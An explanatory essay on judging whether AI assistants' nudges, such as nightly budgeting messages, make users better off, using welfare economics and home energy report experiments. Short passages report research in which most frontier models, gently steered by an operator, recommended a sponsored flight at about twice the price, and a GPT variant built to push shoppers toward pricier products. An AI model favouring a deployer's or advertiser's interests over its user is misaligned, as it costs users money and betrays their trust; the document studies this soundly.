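# Measuring whether AI assistants' nudges make their users better off

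## Nudges, assistants and what it means to be better off

A nudge is an intervention that changes behavior without removing options or changing prices. Examples include enrolling employees in a pension plan by default while letting them opt out, and putting a health warning on a soda can. *When do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?* (Allcott, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) cites a count of more than 200 public agencies that use nudges. Researchers have tested nudges in hundreds of papers, mostly by checking whether people changed what they did. AI assistants such as ChatGPT now remind and advise people in much the same way, but whether this makes their users better off is a separate and harder question than whether it changes their behavior.

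Take a user who links a bank account to an assistant and asks for help saving. Each evening the assistant sends a short message: dining is running over budget, so cook tomorrow. Three months later the user spends $300 a month less than before. It's tempting to count the $300 as the benefit. The writer of TechRadar's *I've been using ChatGPT to keep my spending in check* reckons roughly this way, setting the money saved against the $20 monthly price of the subscription. But before anyone could say that the user gained, they would need to know a good deal more:

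- Whether the messages caused the drop at all. Someone who asks for help saving has usually already decided to save.
- What the user gave up. A forgotten streaming subscription is no loss, while a weekly dinner with friends may be a large one.
- How much time the new habits take, including the time spent reading the messages.
- How the messages feel. A nightly note about money can make a person guilty or anxious, or for that matter proud. Economists call this the psychic cost or benefit of a nudge, and it counts even if spending doesn't move.
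- Whether the user had been overspending in the first place. Bank records can't settle this one.

Every part of the case already exists. In May 2026, OpenAI let paying ChatGPT users in the US connect their financial accounts, and it said that more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about money (*A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT*, 2026). In November, Anthropic added a feature to Claude that analyzes up to two years of transactions (Keverenge, *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*, 2026). Google's Gemini can also analyze spending.

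In OpenAI's demonstration, a user on a $110,000 salary asks to save a little more. ChatGPT proposes capping dining at $450 a month and shopping at $300, with limits on transport and groceries, and estimates the total saving at about $705 a month. That figure is doubtful even as a forecast of behavior. The user had spent about $1,620 on dining in the 98 days to May 9, or roughly $500 a month, so a $450 cap would save about $50 a month, but the plan counts $200. Recalculating every category gives a total of between $240 and $350. OpenAI also had more than 50 finance professionals help evaluate the feature, and the default model scored 79 out of 100 on a benchmark that combines experts' grades for quality with a measure of accuracy. The benchmark grades the model's answers and doesn't track how anyone fares on the budget.

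### Behavior and benefit

To find out whether the messages caused the drop, the company can withhold them from a randomly chosen group of users, called the holdout group. The average treatment effect is the mean spending of everyone else minus the mean spending of the holdout group.

How much the change is worth is a separate question. Suppose a restaurant dinner costs $40, and a tired user orders it as though it were worth $50. Economists often infer values from choices like this one, a method they call revealed preference. They usually express the value as willingness to pay (WTP), the most a person would give up to get something. WTP can be negative. A user who would pay $3 a month to stop the evening messages has a WTP of minus $3 a month for them.

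Suppose the dinner is worth only $30 to this user, who would have enjoyed the leftovers nearly as much and had forgotten that rent was due. The user's bias is the $20 gap between the value implied by the choice and what the dinner is worth to them. A message that stops the order leaves this user $10 better off, before counting any guilt. A second user orders the same dinner, also acts as though it were worth $50, and is right. The same message leaves that user $10 worse off. The two cases look identical on a bank statement. An average treatment effect on spending measures only the change in behavior, so it can't show whether the message improved welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person.

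Averages can also mislead when a nudge mainly changes the behavior of people who didn't need to change. Allcott and colleagues imagine a market for sugary drinks with two kinds of customer. The "inattentives" drink too much because they don't think about their health, while the "health nuts" already drink the amount that is best for them. The inattentives ignore a warning label on the bottle, but the health nuts respond by cutting back further than they should. Average consumption falls, as intended, but nobody is better off. A budgeting assistant could have the same effect, since the people who carefully read a nightly note about their spending may well be the ones who were already careful with money.

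### From a letter to an assistant

Much of what economists have learned about valuing nudges comes from printed letters, especially the home energy report, which compares a household's energy use with its neighbors'. An AI assistant's nudge can be a reminder, suggestion, default, framing or piece of advice, as long as it steers what the user does. Framing means how a choice is presented. Koralus (2025) notes in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that people filling in a form tend to choose differently when asked which option they reject than when asked which they accept, even though the options are the same.

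Unlike the recipient of a letter, a user can tell an assistant that they won't give up Friday dinners, and the advice may improve as a result. But this makes evaluation harder, because no two users receive quite the same treatment, and what each receives depends partly on what they wrote. Personalization, or adapting what a system says to information about the individual user, adds to the difficulty. OpenAI shows two replies to the same request. The reply written without account data suggests cutting takeout from five times a week to two, which is a guess about the user's habits. The reply written with account data names the categories in which the user spent money. Advice like the second can fit the person much better, and for the same reason it can put more pressure on someone who had no problem to begin with.

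Timing differs too. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, paying users can have a task run as often as once an hour, and a task can summarize recent spending. Tasks that respond to events rather than the clock can't yet draw on the finance feature, so ChatGPT doesn't use it to step in at the moment of purchase. Some of the messages start without a request. Connecting an account may create a "Weekly finances update" that the user never set up and has to pause or delete to stop. This is a default in the classic sense, and the company chose it. The direction is deliberate: OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, the announcement of an earlier daily-briefing feature, described a shift from answering questions to being "a proactive assistant that works on your behalf." (The company has since moved to retire Pulse and points its users to scheduled tasks, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*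 explains.)

An assistant's nudges may also serve someone other than the user. Utilities have interests of their own too, but their letters don't recommend unrelated products such as flights. ChatGPT has shown ads to adults on its free and cheapest plans since February 2026, first in the US and by August in several other countries. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to past chats, and promises that ads don't influence answers. It reports steady trust metrics and few users dismissing the ads as encouraging signs, but neither measures whether people bought things worth having. The finance feature launched on plans without ads, so the user in the opening case wouldn't see any. But OpenAI also wants that user to be able to apply for a recommended credit card inside ChatGPT, through its partner Intuit, and the card issuer's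 interests may differ from those of a person trying to spend less.

Models can serve the business that deploys them against the user's interests. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment in which most of 23 frontier models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after the operator gently steered them toward it. The paper also tests four prompts that users could add to protect themselves. The strongest, which helps only users who know to add it, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models and to zero across two OpenAI models.

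Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, list favoring the developer at the user's expense as one of several ways an assistant can be misaligned. They consider an assistant aligned with its user when it benefits the user, at the user's request and in the way the user expects. The unrequested weekly update arguably fails the request condition, even if it turns out to be useful. The definition also needs a theory of what benefits a user.

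### Three accounts of welfare

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, and the right kind of measurement is different for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes them and the standard objections.

Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Much of its appeal is that it's hard to see how something could be good for a person who never enjoys it, directly or indirectly. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life without your knowing they were unreal. Many people wouldn't plug in, so they seem to care about more than how things feel. Hedonists reply that people get more pleasure when they value activities for their own sake, so hedonism itself may support their reluctance to plug in.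 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism after only a brief look at the thought experiment.

A hedonist evaluator would ask users how they feel, preferably often. One existing measure, the U-index, estimates the share of time people spend in an unpleasant state. By this standard the evening guilt counts in full, and the $300 counts only if it changes how the user feels, for example through fewer nights of worry about rent. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on self-reports. In their chapter on well-being, in the same volume as Gabriel and Keeling's, Tomašev, Ktena, Manzini and colleagues point out that people from different cultures may report equivalent experiences differently because they interpret the questions and scales differently.

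On desire theories, a life goes well when the person gets what they want. Economists came to this view partly because pleasure is private and hard to compare, whereas choices can be observed and money gives them a common scale. Revealed preference and WTP belong to this approach. One merit of desire theories is that they let each person decide what makes their life good. They also handle the experience machine easily, since someone who wants to write a novel wouldn't actually write one on the machine.

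But people want incompatible things. The user in the opening case wanted takeout on Tuesday and a down payment in three years. Both wants show up in the user's choices, since the user ordered the takeout but also set up the messages. Some desire theorists give priority to wants about one's life as a whole, which favors the down payment. Others count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. Their standard example is a monk, raised in a monastery from childhood, who turns down work outside as a cook or gardener because he doesn't know what either job would be like. Economists do something similar when they measure bias, correcting a choice for what the person missed. Gabriel and Keeling see an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough to align an AI system with its user, since preferences can rest on bad information or adapt to circumstances. The messages may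 also have changed what the user wants.

The life-satisfaction survey, in which people rate their lives overall, is harder to place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that many psychologists who use such measures are assuming some form of hedonism. *Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, argues instead that judging well-being by life satisfaction amounts to a desire theory about one's life as a whole. The second reading seems to fit the survey question better, because a person can be satisfied with a life that includes a lot of unpleasant evenings.

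Objective list theories hold that certain things, often including knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. An evaluator with a list would look for observable indicators, such as the user's health, time with friends, or ability to manage a budget when the assistant is switched off. Somebody has to write the list, and critics find it elitist to tell people that something they neither want nor enjoy is good for them. One reply is a hybrid theory, which counts an item only when the person also wants or enjoys it.

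Autonomy is a natural candidate for the list, and it is the basis of Koralus's objection to nudging at the scale of AI, which applies even when the advice is good. Koralus worries that people steered through one choice after another end up with a kind of "autocomplete for life," in which their priorities no longer start with them. A hedonist would count this as a harm only if it made those people feel worse.

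Money isn't an end in itself on any of the three accounts. It's easy to count, but Tomašev and colleagues use it as their example of a poor proxy for well-being, because having more of it often doesn't make life more satisfying. Health can also be a weak proxy. In a study they cite of people near the end of life, illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in reported well-being. They ask developers who set out to improve well-being to be open about what they assume it is. The choice of account matters for the Friday dinners, but often it won't matter much. An assistant that catches a forgotten bill before the late fee, for example, helps its user by almost any standard.

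Some researchers use people's choices to model what they value, then calculate a nudge's welfare effect from the model, often with data from field experiments such as those on energy reports. Others ask people to pay to receive or avoid a nudge, or measure each person's mistake directly. In all these methods, the nudge may have shaped the choices that researchers rely on. For AI assistants, the most plentiful evidence is users' ratings and continued use. Researchers also run randomized trials of AI advice, temporarily take an assistant away from some of its users, and survey people about what it does for them. The cheapest method is to test the model automatically, without human users.

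## How economists calculate the welfare effect of a nudge

To value a nudge, economists list what a person cares about and work out how the nudge changes each of those things. *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2016) does this for home energy reports, which are letters to households about their energy use. Evaluations often compare the cost of sending the letters with the value of the energy saved, which leaves out what households gave up to use less energy and how they felt about the letters.

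### The household's gain

In the model, a household spends its income on energy and on everything else. Let y be its income, e the number of units of energy it uses, p the price of a unit, and x the money left for other things. Energy provides enjoyment worth f(e), for example from a warm living room. The last ingredient is "moral utility," which equals m − μ·e. Here μ (mu) is the guilt the household feels about each unit it uses, measured in dollars. The term m covers feelings that don't depend on use, such as plain irritation at getting the letter. The household's welfare, U, is the sum:

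U = x + f(e) + m − μ·e

The money left for other things is income minus the energy bill, so x = y − p·e. Substituting gives

U = y − p·e + f(e) + m − μ·e

Now compare the same household with and without the letter. Income and the price of energy don't change, so y drops out. Writing Δ for "change in" and M for moral utility as a whole, what remains is

consumer's gain = −p·Δe + Δf + ΔM

The welfare effect is the sum of the money saved, the change in enjoyment, and the change in moral utility. If energy use falls, Δe is negative and the money term is positive. The enjoyment term is usually negative, and it must include everything else people give up to use less energy, such as the money spent on new insulation and the time spent adjusting the thermostat.

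A letter can cut a household's energy use by correcting a mistake or by making people feel guilty. The household uses energy until the enjoyment it expects from one more unit, minus any guilt, equals the price. The enjoyment it expects may differ from the enjoyment it gets. So a letter that corrects a 20-cent overestimate of each unit's value reduces energy use by the same amount as a letter that adds 20 cents of guilt per unit.

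The effects on welfare differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. A household uses 100 units at $1 each, and a letter reduces its use to 90, as a 20-cent price rise would have. The household saves $10 in every version of the example.

If the letter works by giving the household accurate information, the household had been overvaluing each unit by 20 cents. The ten units it gives up were really worth between 80 cents and $1 each, or $9 in total. It saves $10 by not buying them, so it is $1 better off.

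If the letter works by shaming the household, the household was already judging the value of its energy use correctly. The ten units it gave up were worth between $1 and $1.20 each, or $11 in total, so it loses $1 by giving them up to save $10. It also feels 20 cents of guilt about each of the 90 units it still uses, which adds $18 and leaves it $19 worse off.

A letter can also make people proud. If the household feels pride worth 20 cents for every unit it stays below a reference level of 120, it gains $6 from pride, loses the same $1 on the units given up, and ends up $5 better off. The household uses 90 units in all of these cases. The theory doesn't limit how good or bad the feelings can be, so without evidence about them, the drop in energy use doesn't show whether the household is better or worse off.

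### Adding everyone else

Social welfare includes three more things. Somebody has to pay for the letter, at a cost of C per household. The energy company loses its profit margin, π, on each unit it no longer sells. And each unit does some harm to third parties, φ, mostly through pollution. Added up over all households,

change in social welfare = consumer's gain − C + (π − φ)·Δe

Suppose the letter costs 50 cents, the company's margin is 20 cents a unit and each unit does 30 cents of harm to other people. Using ten fewer units then costs the company $2 and spares other people $3 of harm. The informative letter raises social welfare by $1.50, and the shaming letter lowers it by $18.50.

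The company's lost profit counts against an energy-saving program because part of the household's $10 saving is money the company would otherwise have earned. That part is a transfer rather than a gain to society. If the margin were larger than the harm, the drop in energy use would count against the letter. The formula also treats a dollar as equally valuable whoever has it, which makes the effects easier to add up but is hard to defend when the households are poor and the shareholders aren't.

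Allcott and Kessler asked households how much they would pay for more letters, instead of measuring money, enjoyment and guilt separately. They found that the usual method, which ignores what else the households lose, overstated the welfare gain by a factor of 3.7.

### Emotional taxes

The shaming letter is an example of what Glaeser, in *Paternalism and Psychology* (2006), called an "emotional tax." With a real tax of 20 cents a unit, the household would pay $18 on its 90 units and lose $1 by cutting back, so it would be worse off by the same $19. But the government would have $18 to spend or give back, while the letter raises no revenue.

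Most of this loss comes from behavior that doesn't change. Someone who keeps smoking after a campaign against cigarettes enjoys it less and gets nothing in return. Glaeser credits Loewenstein and O'Donoghue with the comparison to a tax. They worried that campaigns against obesity would make people ashamed of eating. He also doubts that antismoking campaigns worked only by informing people, since polls suggested that most people already overestimated the risks. Still, he accepts that governments can't entirely avoid this kind of influence and that it is sometimes useful.

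A nudge can also act as an emotional subsidy instead of an emotional tax, like the letter that made the household proud. The lack of revenue can also be an advantage. In *Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents* (2020), Farhi and Gabaix consider a sugary drink that only poor people buy, and buy too much of. A tax would reduce their consumption but also take money from them. A nudge could reduce it by the same amount and leave them the money. If the government cares enough about the incomes of the poor, and their mistake is large enough, the nudge is better.

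That result assumes that the nudge is painless. In their general model, Farhi and Gabaix give each person a "nudgeability," which is how much the nudge shifts that person's choices, and an "aversiveness," which is how unpleasant the person finds it. They write that, to their knowledge, researchers had measured how nudges affect decisions but not how they affect utility. Allcott and Kessler's experiment is a partial exception, because the amount people will pay for a letter reflects the feelings it causes, combined with everything else that affects its value to them.

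### When people make different mistakes

How good a nudge is also depends on whom it influences. A later model by Allcott and colleagues, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, makes this precise for a single yes-or-no purchase. A person buys if

v + γ + τ > p

Here v is what the product is worth to the person, γ (gamma) is the person's bias, τ (tau) is the effect of the nudge, and p is the price. The tired user ordered the $40 dinner because v was $30 and γ was $20, which together exceed the price. An evening message stops that order only if τ is below minus $10.

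In a hypothetical market, two people, A and B, can each buy a product that costs 5 to make and sells for 5. The product is worth 4 to A, who has a bias of 3 and so acts as though it were worth 7. It is worth 6 to B, who has no bias. Both buy it. A loses 1 and B gains 1, so total welfare is 0.

A nudge of −2.5 that influences only A makes A act as though the product were worth 4.5. A doesn't buy, which raises welfare by 1. If the same nudge influences only B, B acts as though the product were worth 3.5 and doesn't buy, which lowers welfare by 1. Purchases fall from two to one in both cases, so the average treatment effect is the same.

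| | A's error (γ + τ) | B's error (γ + τ) | Average error | Variance of errors | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Nudge influences A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Nudge influences B | 3 | −2.5 | 0.25 | 7.56 | −1 |

To illustrate Glaeser's point, suppose also that reading the message is unpleasant and lowers each person's welfare by 0.6. Stopping A's mistaken purchase raises welfare by 1, but the unpleasantness lowers it by 1.2 in total, so the nudge's net effect is −0.2. Half of the 1.2 falls on B, who had no mistake to correct and bought the product anyway.

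The table also shows what separates the good nudge from the bad one. Both bring the average error down from 1.5 to 0.25. The nudge that influences A narrows the spread of errors, and the nudge that influences B widens it. (The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, a standard measure of spread.)

This holds for whole markets too. Picture a large crowd in which the product is worth a bit more than the price to some people and a bit less to others. A small error changes the decisions of only those who were nearly indifferent, and they lose little by it. An error twice as large changes twice as many decisions, and each wrong decision costs twice as much on average. So the total loss grows with the square of the error. The average squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance, which gives

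change in welfare ≈ −½ · s · [change in (average error)² + change in variance of errors] + change in psychic benefits

where s is the number of people who would stop buying if the price rose by 1. This version leaves out taxes, profit margins and harm to third parties, and assumes that the nudge doesn't affect the price. (Harm to third parties is easy to put back, by adding it to each person's bias.)

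A nudge with an average effect in the right direction shrinks the first term in the brackets. This is the sense behind the usual practice of reporting average effects. But the change in variance can outweigh it, and that change has two parts of its own:

change in variance = 2 · Cov(γ, τ) + Var(τ)

The covariance, Cov(γ, τ), is negative when the nudge most discourages the people who overvalue the product most, and this good targeting raises welfare. Var(τ) measures how unevenly people respond, and it always lowers the nudge's welfare effect. If people respond differently for reasons unrelated to their mistakes, the nudge adds noise to their decisions. For example, energy labels on cars and appliances state the running cost at the national average level of use, so a label that is right on average can still be wrong for almost everyone who reads it.

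A nudge can also do good when its average effect is zero. In one of the paper's examples, two-thirds of people overvalue a product and the other third undervalue it by the same amount. A nudge removes half of the error among those who overvalue it and all of the error among those who undervalue it. These changes cancel out in the average, but everyone's judgment improves. Similarly, a budgeting assistant that persuaded some users to spend less and some anxious savers to spend more could look useless in a trial that reported only average spending.

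The paper gives no reliable rule for predicting which nudges will widen the spread of errors, but it suggests that likely candidates are messages people will interpret differently, such as a warning that doesn't say how large the harm is. In its experiments, labels on cars and sugary drinks reduced demand for the less desirable product as intended, but widened the spread of errors enough that they may have lowered welfare.

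### When the average drops out

In two situations, apart from any psychic costs, a nudge's impact on total welfare (for buyers, sellers and the government combined) depends only on the spread of its effects, not on their average.

One is a fixed supply. For example, a single concert seat goes to the higher bidder. It is worth 6 to one fan and 4 to another, but both overvalue it by 3, so they bid up to 9 and 7. The first fan gets the seat, despite the bias. A nudge that lowers both bids by 2 changes the price but not who gets the seat. A nudge that removes only the first fan's bias lowers that fan's limit to 6, so the seat goes to the second fan. Welfare then falls by 2 because the nudge reduced the bias for one fan and not the other.

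Most markets lie between the concert seat and a product that sellers will supply in any quantity at the same price. Economists measure where a market lies by its pass-through rate, the share of a tax on sellers that ends up in the price buyers pay, which is zero for the concert seat. The full formula multiplies the average-error term by this rate, so the average error matters less where supply responds less to price. When a nudge lowers the price, buyers gain at the sellers' expense, even if total welfare doesn't change. When a nudge makes people want a product more, the price rises for everyone, including buyers who weren't making a mistake. In the paper's appendix, Allcott and colleagues show that this transfer from buyers to sellers can be larger than the nudge's total gain in efficiency.

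In the other situation, the government has already set a tax at the best level. If everyone overvalues a product by 3, a tax of 3 leads everyone to buy only when the product is worth its cost. A nudge that lowers everyone's valuation by 1 would then only allow the government to cut the tax to 2. But a uniform tax can't treat people differently. In the market with A and B, a tax high enough to put off A, who acts as though the product were worth 7, would put off B first, so no tax could do what the nudge that influenced only A did. Similarly, if everyone has the same bias and a nudge removes the bias for half of them, no single tax is right for both halves any more.

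Neither situation seems to apply to an assistant that discourages takeout. Restaurants can cook more or fewer dinners, and governments don't set takeout taxes to offset the misjudgments of tired people. So the nudge's average effect still matters, along with its spread. The average would matter less for an assistant that recommends apartments in a tight rental market, where making all its users want the apartments more would mainly push up rents.

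Economists can score a nudge without considering the market, by checking whether it reduces people's average squared error. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi proposed a measure like this in 2022 for judging financial education. Allcott and colleagues show that it agrees with their own measure of welfare only when there is no tax, markup or psychic cost, and when sellers would pass any tax on to buyers in full. Markups matter because they already discourage buying. If a seller charges 3 more than a product costs to make and buyers overvalue it by 3, the two distortions cancel. Correcting the buyers' mistake then makes the market as a whole less efficient, although the buyers themselves may still benefit.

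### The same terms for an AI assistant

The table shows what each term means for the budgeting assistant that sends a note about dining every evening, and what the company could learn about each one from its usage logs, including spending data from linked accounts.

| Term | For the budgeting assistant | What usage logs show |
|---|---|---|
| Money saved | Less spending on dining and shopping | Spending in linked accounts; a holdout group is necessary to isolate the part that the notes caused |
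| Change in enjoyment | Dinners missed, time spent cooking and reading notes | Time in the app, but little else |
| Moral utility | Guilt about the nightly note, pride in a good month | Hints only, such as a complaint or a paused task |
| Program cost | Computing and staff | Amount of use; the cost itself is in the company's accounts |
| Profits | Restaurants' lost margins; the AI company's fees, ads and commissions | Perhaps the company's own revenue, not the restaurants' margins |
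| Third parties | A partner who shares the budget, friends who miss the dinners | Almost nothing |
| Value (v) and bias (γ) | What takeout is worth to the user, and how far the user misjudges it | Whether the user bought, which depends on the sum of the two |
| Nudge effect (τ) | How much the note changes what the user would pay | The average change in purchases, given a holdout group |

The profits row can hide a loss to the assistant's user. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) randomly assigned shoppers to traditional search, GPT, Gemini, or a version of GPT they had designed to steer people toward more expensive products. All of the AI assistants increased spending, and the one designed to steer people increased it most. Differences in perceived product quality didn't explain the result. Suppose a shopper pays $10 extra for a product that is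 no better and costs no more to make. The shopper's loss and the seller's gain cancel out in the formula for social welfare, so the steering looks harmless. An alignment evaluation therefore has to report the consumer's gain as well as the social total.

Logs give the least information about the bottom two rows. An order for takeout shows that v + γ + τ was more than the price, but not how much each term contributed. Even τ is hard to estimate for an individual, because the log looks the same whether a note only just prevented an order or prevented it by a wide margin.

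Allcott and colleagues say researchers need two things to measure the spread of errors and the targeting of a nudge: each person's demand with and without the nudge, and an estimate of each person's bias. Demand is easier to measure with an assistant than with a letter, because the company could switch the notes on and off at random for the same user from week to week. The measurement would still be imperfect, since a user may remember last week's note. The estimate of bias has to come from outside the logs.

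Researchers can design an experiment to set off a known bias, but they don't know in advance which bias, if any, affects a real choice such as a dinner order. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports on 3,793 adults in the UK and US who faced four scenarios, each designed to set off a particular bias. One was the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to persist with something because one has already spent on it. Some participants saw no AI advice, some had to click for it, some saw it by default, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. AI sometimes reduced bias, depending on the bias and on how the advice was designed.

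When a full welfare analysis isn't feasible, Allcott and colleagues suggest checking whether a nudge has larger effects on the people who probably make larger mistakes. Some early evidence on AI financial advice isn't encouraging by this test. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of adults to write prompts about spending and investing, then simulated the lifetime effects of following the answers. GPT-5.2's advice moved people toward what standard theory recommends, including larger savings buffers and more use of diversified stock funds. But Blumberg (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that prompts by women and by people with less financial literacy drew advice that led to less wealth.

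If people who know less about finance also make larger financial mistakes, the advice is poorly targeted because it gives the least help to the people who make the largest mistakes, even though its average effect is in the right direction. The simulation can't establish this for actual users, because it assumes that everyone follows the advice and so doesn't show who would respond to it, and because a plan that builds less wealth may still suit someone who dislikes risk.

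## What energy-report experiments show about behavior

A home energy report is a letter, usually two pages long, that a utility sends to a household every month or every few months. A bar graph at the top compares the household's recent energy use with that of 100 neighbors in homes of similar size. The tips that follow vary by household, so one that uses a lot of electricity in summer is more likely to get advice about efficient air conditioners. Utilities enroll households by default and usually hire a company to produce the letters. The oldest and largest is Opower, which Oracle acquired in 2016.

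Energy reports are easier to test than most nudges. A utility can create a control group by randomly choosing some households not to receive them. Meters then record energy use in every household, including those that throw the reports away unopened. Utilities also have a reason to run rigorous trials, because most buy the reports to meet state conservation requirements and must show regulators that the savings are real. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) counts 111 randomized trials of Opower's program by February 2013, covering 8.6 million households at 58 utilities. Trials have continued since. Knittel and Stolper (2024) had data on 15 randomized waves covering 902,581 customers of one company, Eversource.

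### The experiment behind the reports

The reports grew out of much smaller studies. The best known is *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2007). The researchers read the electricity meters of 290 households in San Marcos, California, and twice left a message on each door. The message gave the household's daily use, the neighborhood average and some tips for saving energy. For a random half of the households, the researchers also drew a happy face if the household had used less than average or a sad face if it had used more.

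| Use at the start | Message | Before (kWh a day) | One week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Comparison only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average | Comparison and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Comparison only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average | Comparison and happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

Households that had used less electricity than average and saw only the comparison went on to use about 9% more. Schultz and colleagues call this a boomerang effect and argue that people treat the average as a standard, so households below it increase their use. The happy face seemed to prevent this by signaling approval of low use.

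Every household in the experiment received a message, which makes the before-and-after changes hard to interpret. Even without a message, households that use unusually little electricity in one fortnight tend to use more in the next, and those that use unusually much tend to use less. The researchers randomly assigned only the faces. Among low users, the gap between households with a face and those without was 0.65 kWh a day in the first week, about 1.4 times its standard error, which could easily be chance. Over the next three weeks, the gap was 0.88 kWh, about twice its standard error, but the researchers had excluded 41 households that moved from one side of the average to the other. This is some evidence for the boomerang effect, but weaker than the table first suggests.

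Schultz and colleagues call the rise in electricity use among low users "destructive" because their aim was conservation, but it may not have been bad for the households. A family that had been enduring hot afternoons to save electricity might be better off using its fan after learning that its neighbors weren't doing the same.

### What happens when the letters stop

Allcott (2011), in *Social norms and energy conservation*, used trials of Opower's letters with 600,000 households and found that the average program cut energy use by 2.0%. A short-run rise of 11% to 20% in the price of electricity would have cut use by as much.

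Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, studied whether energy savings last after the letters stop. They followed 234,000 households at three utilities for four to five years. After about two years, the letters stopped for about 36,000 randomly chosen recipient households and continued for the rest.

One of the utilities had meters that recorded use every day, so Allcott and Rogers could track households' responses day by day. Within a week or two of the first letter, the average household was using 0.3 to 0.4 kWh a day less, about what it would save by turning off six 60-watt bulbs for an hour each day. Households that received letters quarterly lost about half of that initial saving within two months, then cut back again when the next letter came. This cycle weakened after the first four letters, when the immediate response to each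 new one was less than a fifth of its earlier size.

By then the savings no longer depended on the latest letter. In households whose letters stopped, the effect shrank by only 10% to 20% a year. The research center J-PAL puts their continuing savings at about 0.6 kWh a day, or 2% of electricity use. Households that kept receiving letters still saved 50% to 60% more in the third to fifth years than those that didn't. Regulators' analysts had usually assumed that savings end when the letters do. On that assumption, the programs would have saved $41 to $63 of electricity per household over the period. They actually saved $100 to $149.

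Allcott and Rogers suggest that the letters at first remind people to turn off the lights, and that people gradually build habits or buy more efficient equipment. The letters led more households to join the utilities' other programs, such as rebates for insulation, but this explains only a small share of the savings. The rest must come from habits and purchases too small to appear in the utilities' records.

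Whether savings persist after the letters stop also affects the welfare calculation. If each letter works by making people feel guilty, the household has to feel guilty again every month to keep saving. Savings that continue for years without letters suggest a habit that takes little effort to keep up, or an appliance the household has already bought. An AI company could run the same test by switching off an assistant's messages for a random subset of the users who have had them for a year. It couldn't measure what remains after the messages stop with only an ordinary holdout group, which never gets them.

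### Where the programs stand now

Roughly two-thirds of the 53 largest US utilities ran home energy report programs between 2021 and 2023, according to *Home Energy Reports and Beyond* (Sussman, Johnson and Bradley-Wright, 2026). The review was written for the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, a nonprofit, with funding from Opower, two utilities and two other companies in the business. The review concludes that home energy reports change behavior at about the same rate as when they were new.

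The cited figures are consistent with a modest decline in savings. The council's 2016 review found a median saving of about 1.6% of electricity, while a later analysis of programs from 2018 to 2022 found a weighted mean of 1.16%, although a median and a weighted mean aren't strictly comparable. In 13 newer evaluations, savings ranged from 0.31% to 2.29%. Sussman and colleagues attribute the low figures to programs in their first year or two, before savings have built up. The best evidence that savings last comes from Puget Sound, where households that began receiving letters in 2008 were still using 1.3% less electricity than their control group when evaluators returned to the data in 2022.

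Individual customers save little money. Opower estimates that a customer in California saves $7 to $29 a year. Some regulators have also become less supportive of the programs. New York now encourages utilities to focus on longer-lasting measures such as better building insulation, and as of March 2026 Rhode Island was considering whether to allow only emailed reports, which save less energy than paper ones.

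### Why early results run high

One reason to expect a decline is that the first places to try a program are seldom typical. Allcott (2015) used detailed data on 508,000 households at Opower's first ten sites to predict the savings at the next 101. The predictions accounted for differences between customers, such as income and type of housing, but were still too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, a large error when the effect is under 2%. In a nationwide program, the shortfall would be $560 million to $920 million of electricity.

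Each of the first ten trials measured the effect correctly for its own customers. But utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more. Many utilities also began with heavy users, who have more to cut, and added everyone else later. For-profit utilities tended to join late and get smaller effects, perhaps because their customers take less notice of them. Allcott notes that the San Marcos experiment, in a wealthy suburb, found effects three to six times as large as even those at the first ten Opower sites.

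An AI company that tests a budgeting feature on paying subscribers who chose to link their bank accounts should expect something similar when it extends the feature to everyone. Running more trials doesn't help if all the participants are enthusiasts.

Garg, Ko and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem in *Scaling Low-Cost Digital Interventions* by drawing their sample at random from the people a program would actually reach. The sample was 45,000 customers in Hanoi who had already installed the electricity utility's app. A third of them saw a new display of their current price per unit, which rises in six steps as a household uses more. Another third saw their bill so far that month, and the rest saw the ordinary app. Neither display reduced average electricity use, and the sample was large enough to rule out a saving of even 1%.

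The displays didn't get any more households to open the app, so they could affect only those that opened it anyway. Households that already used the app engaged with it a little more if they had the price display. Garg and colleagues found signs of small savings only among regular users of the app, mostly late in the billing cycle, when the price per unit is higher. A letter or an assistant's evening message arrives without the recipient having to look for it, but a spending dashboard that users must remember to visit is more like the app in Hanoi.

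### Publication bias

Another problem with the evidence on nudges in general is that journals prefer positive results. Suppose 20 teams run small trials of a weak nudge, and journals publish only the trials with statistically significant results. In a small trial, a weak effect is significant only if chance exaggerates it, so the published trials will make the nudge look strong.

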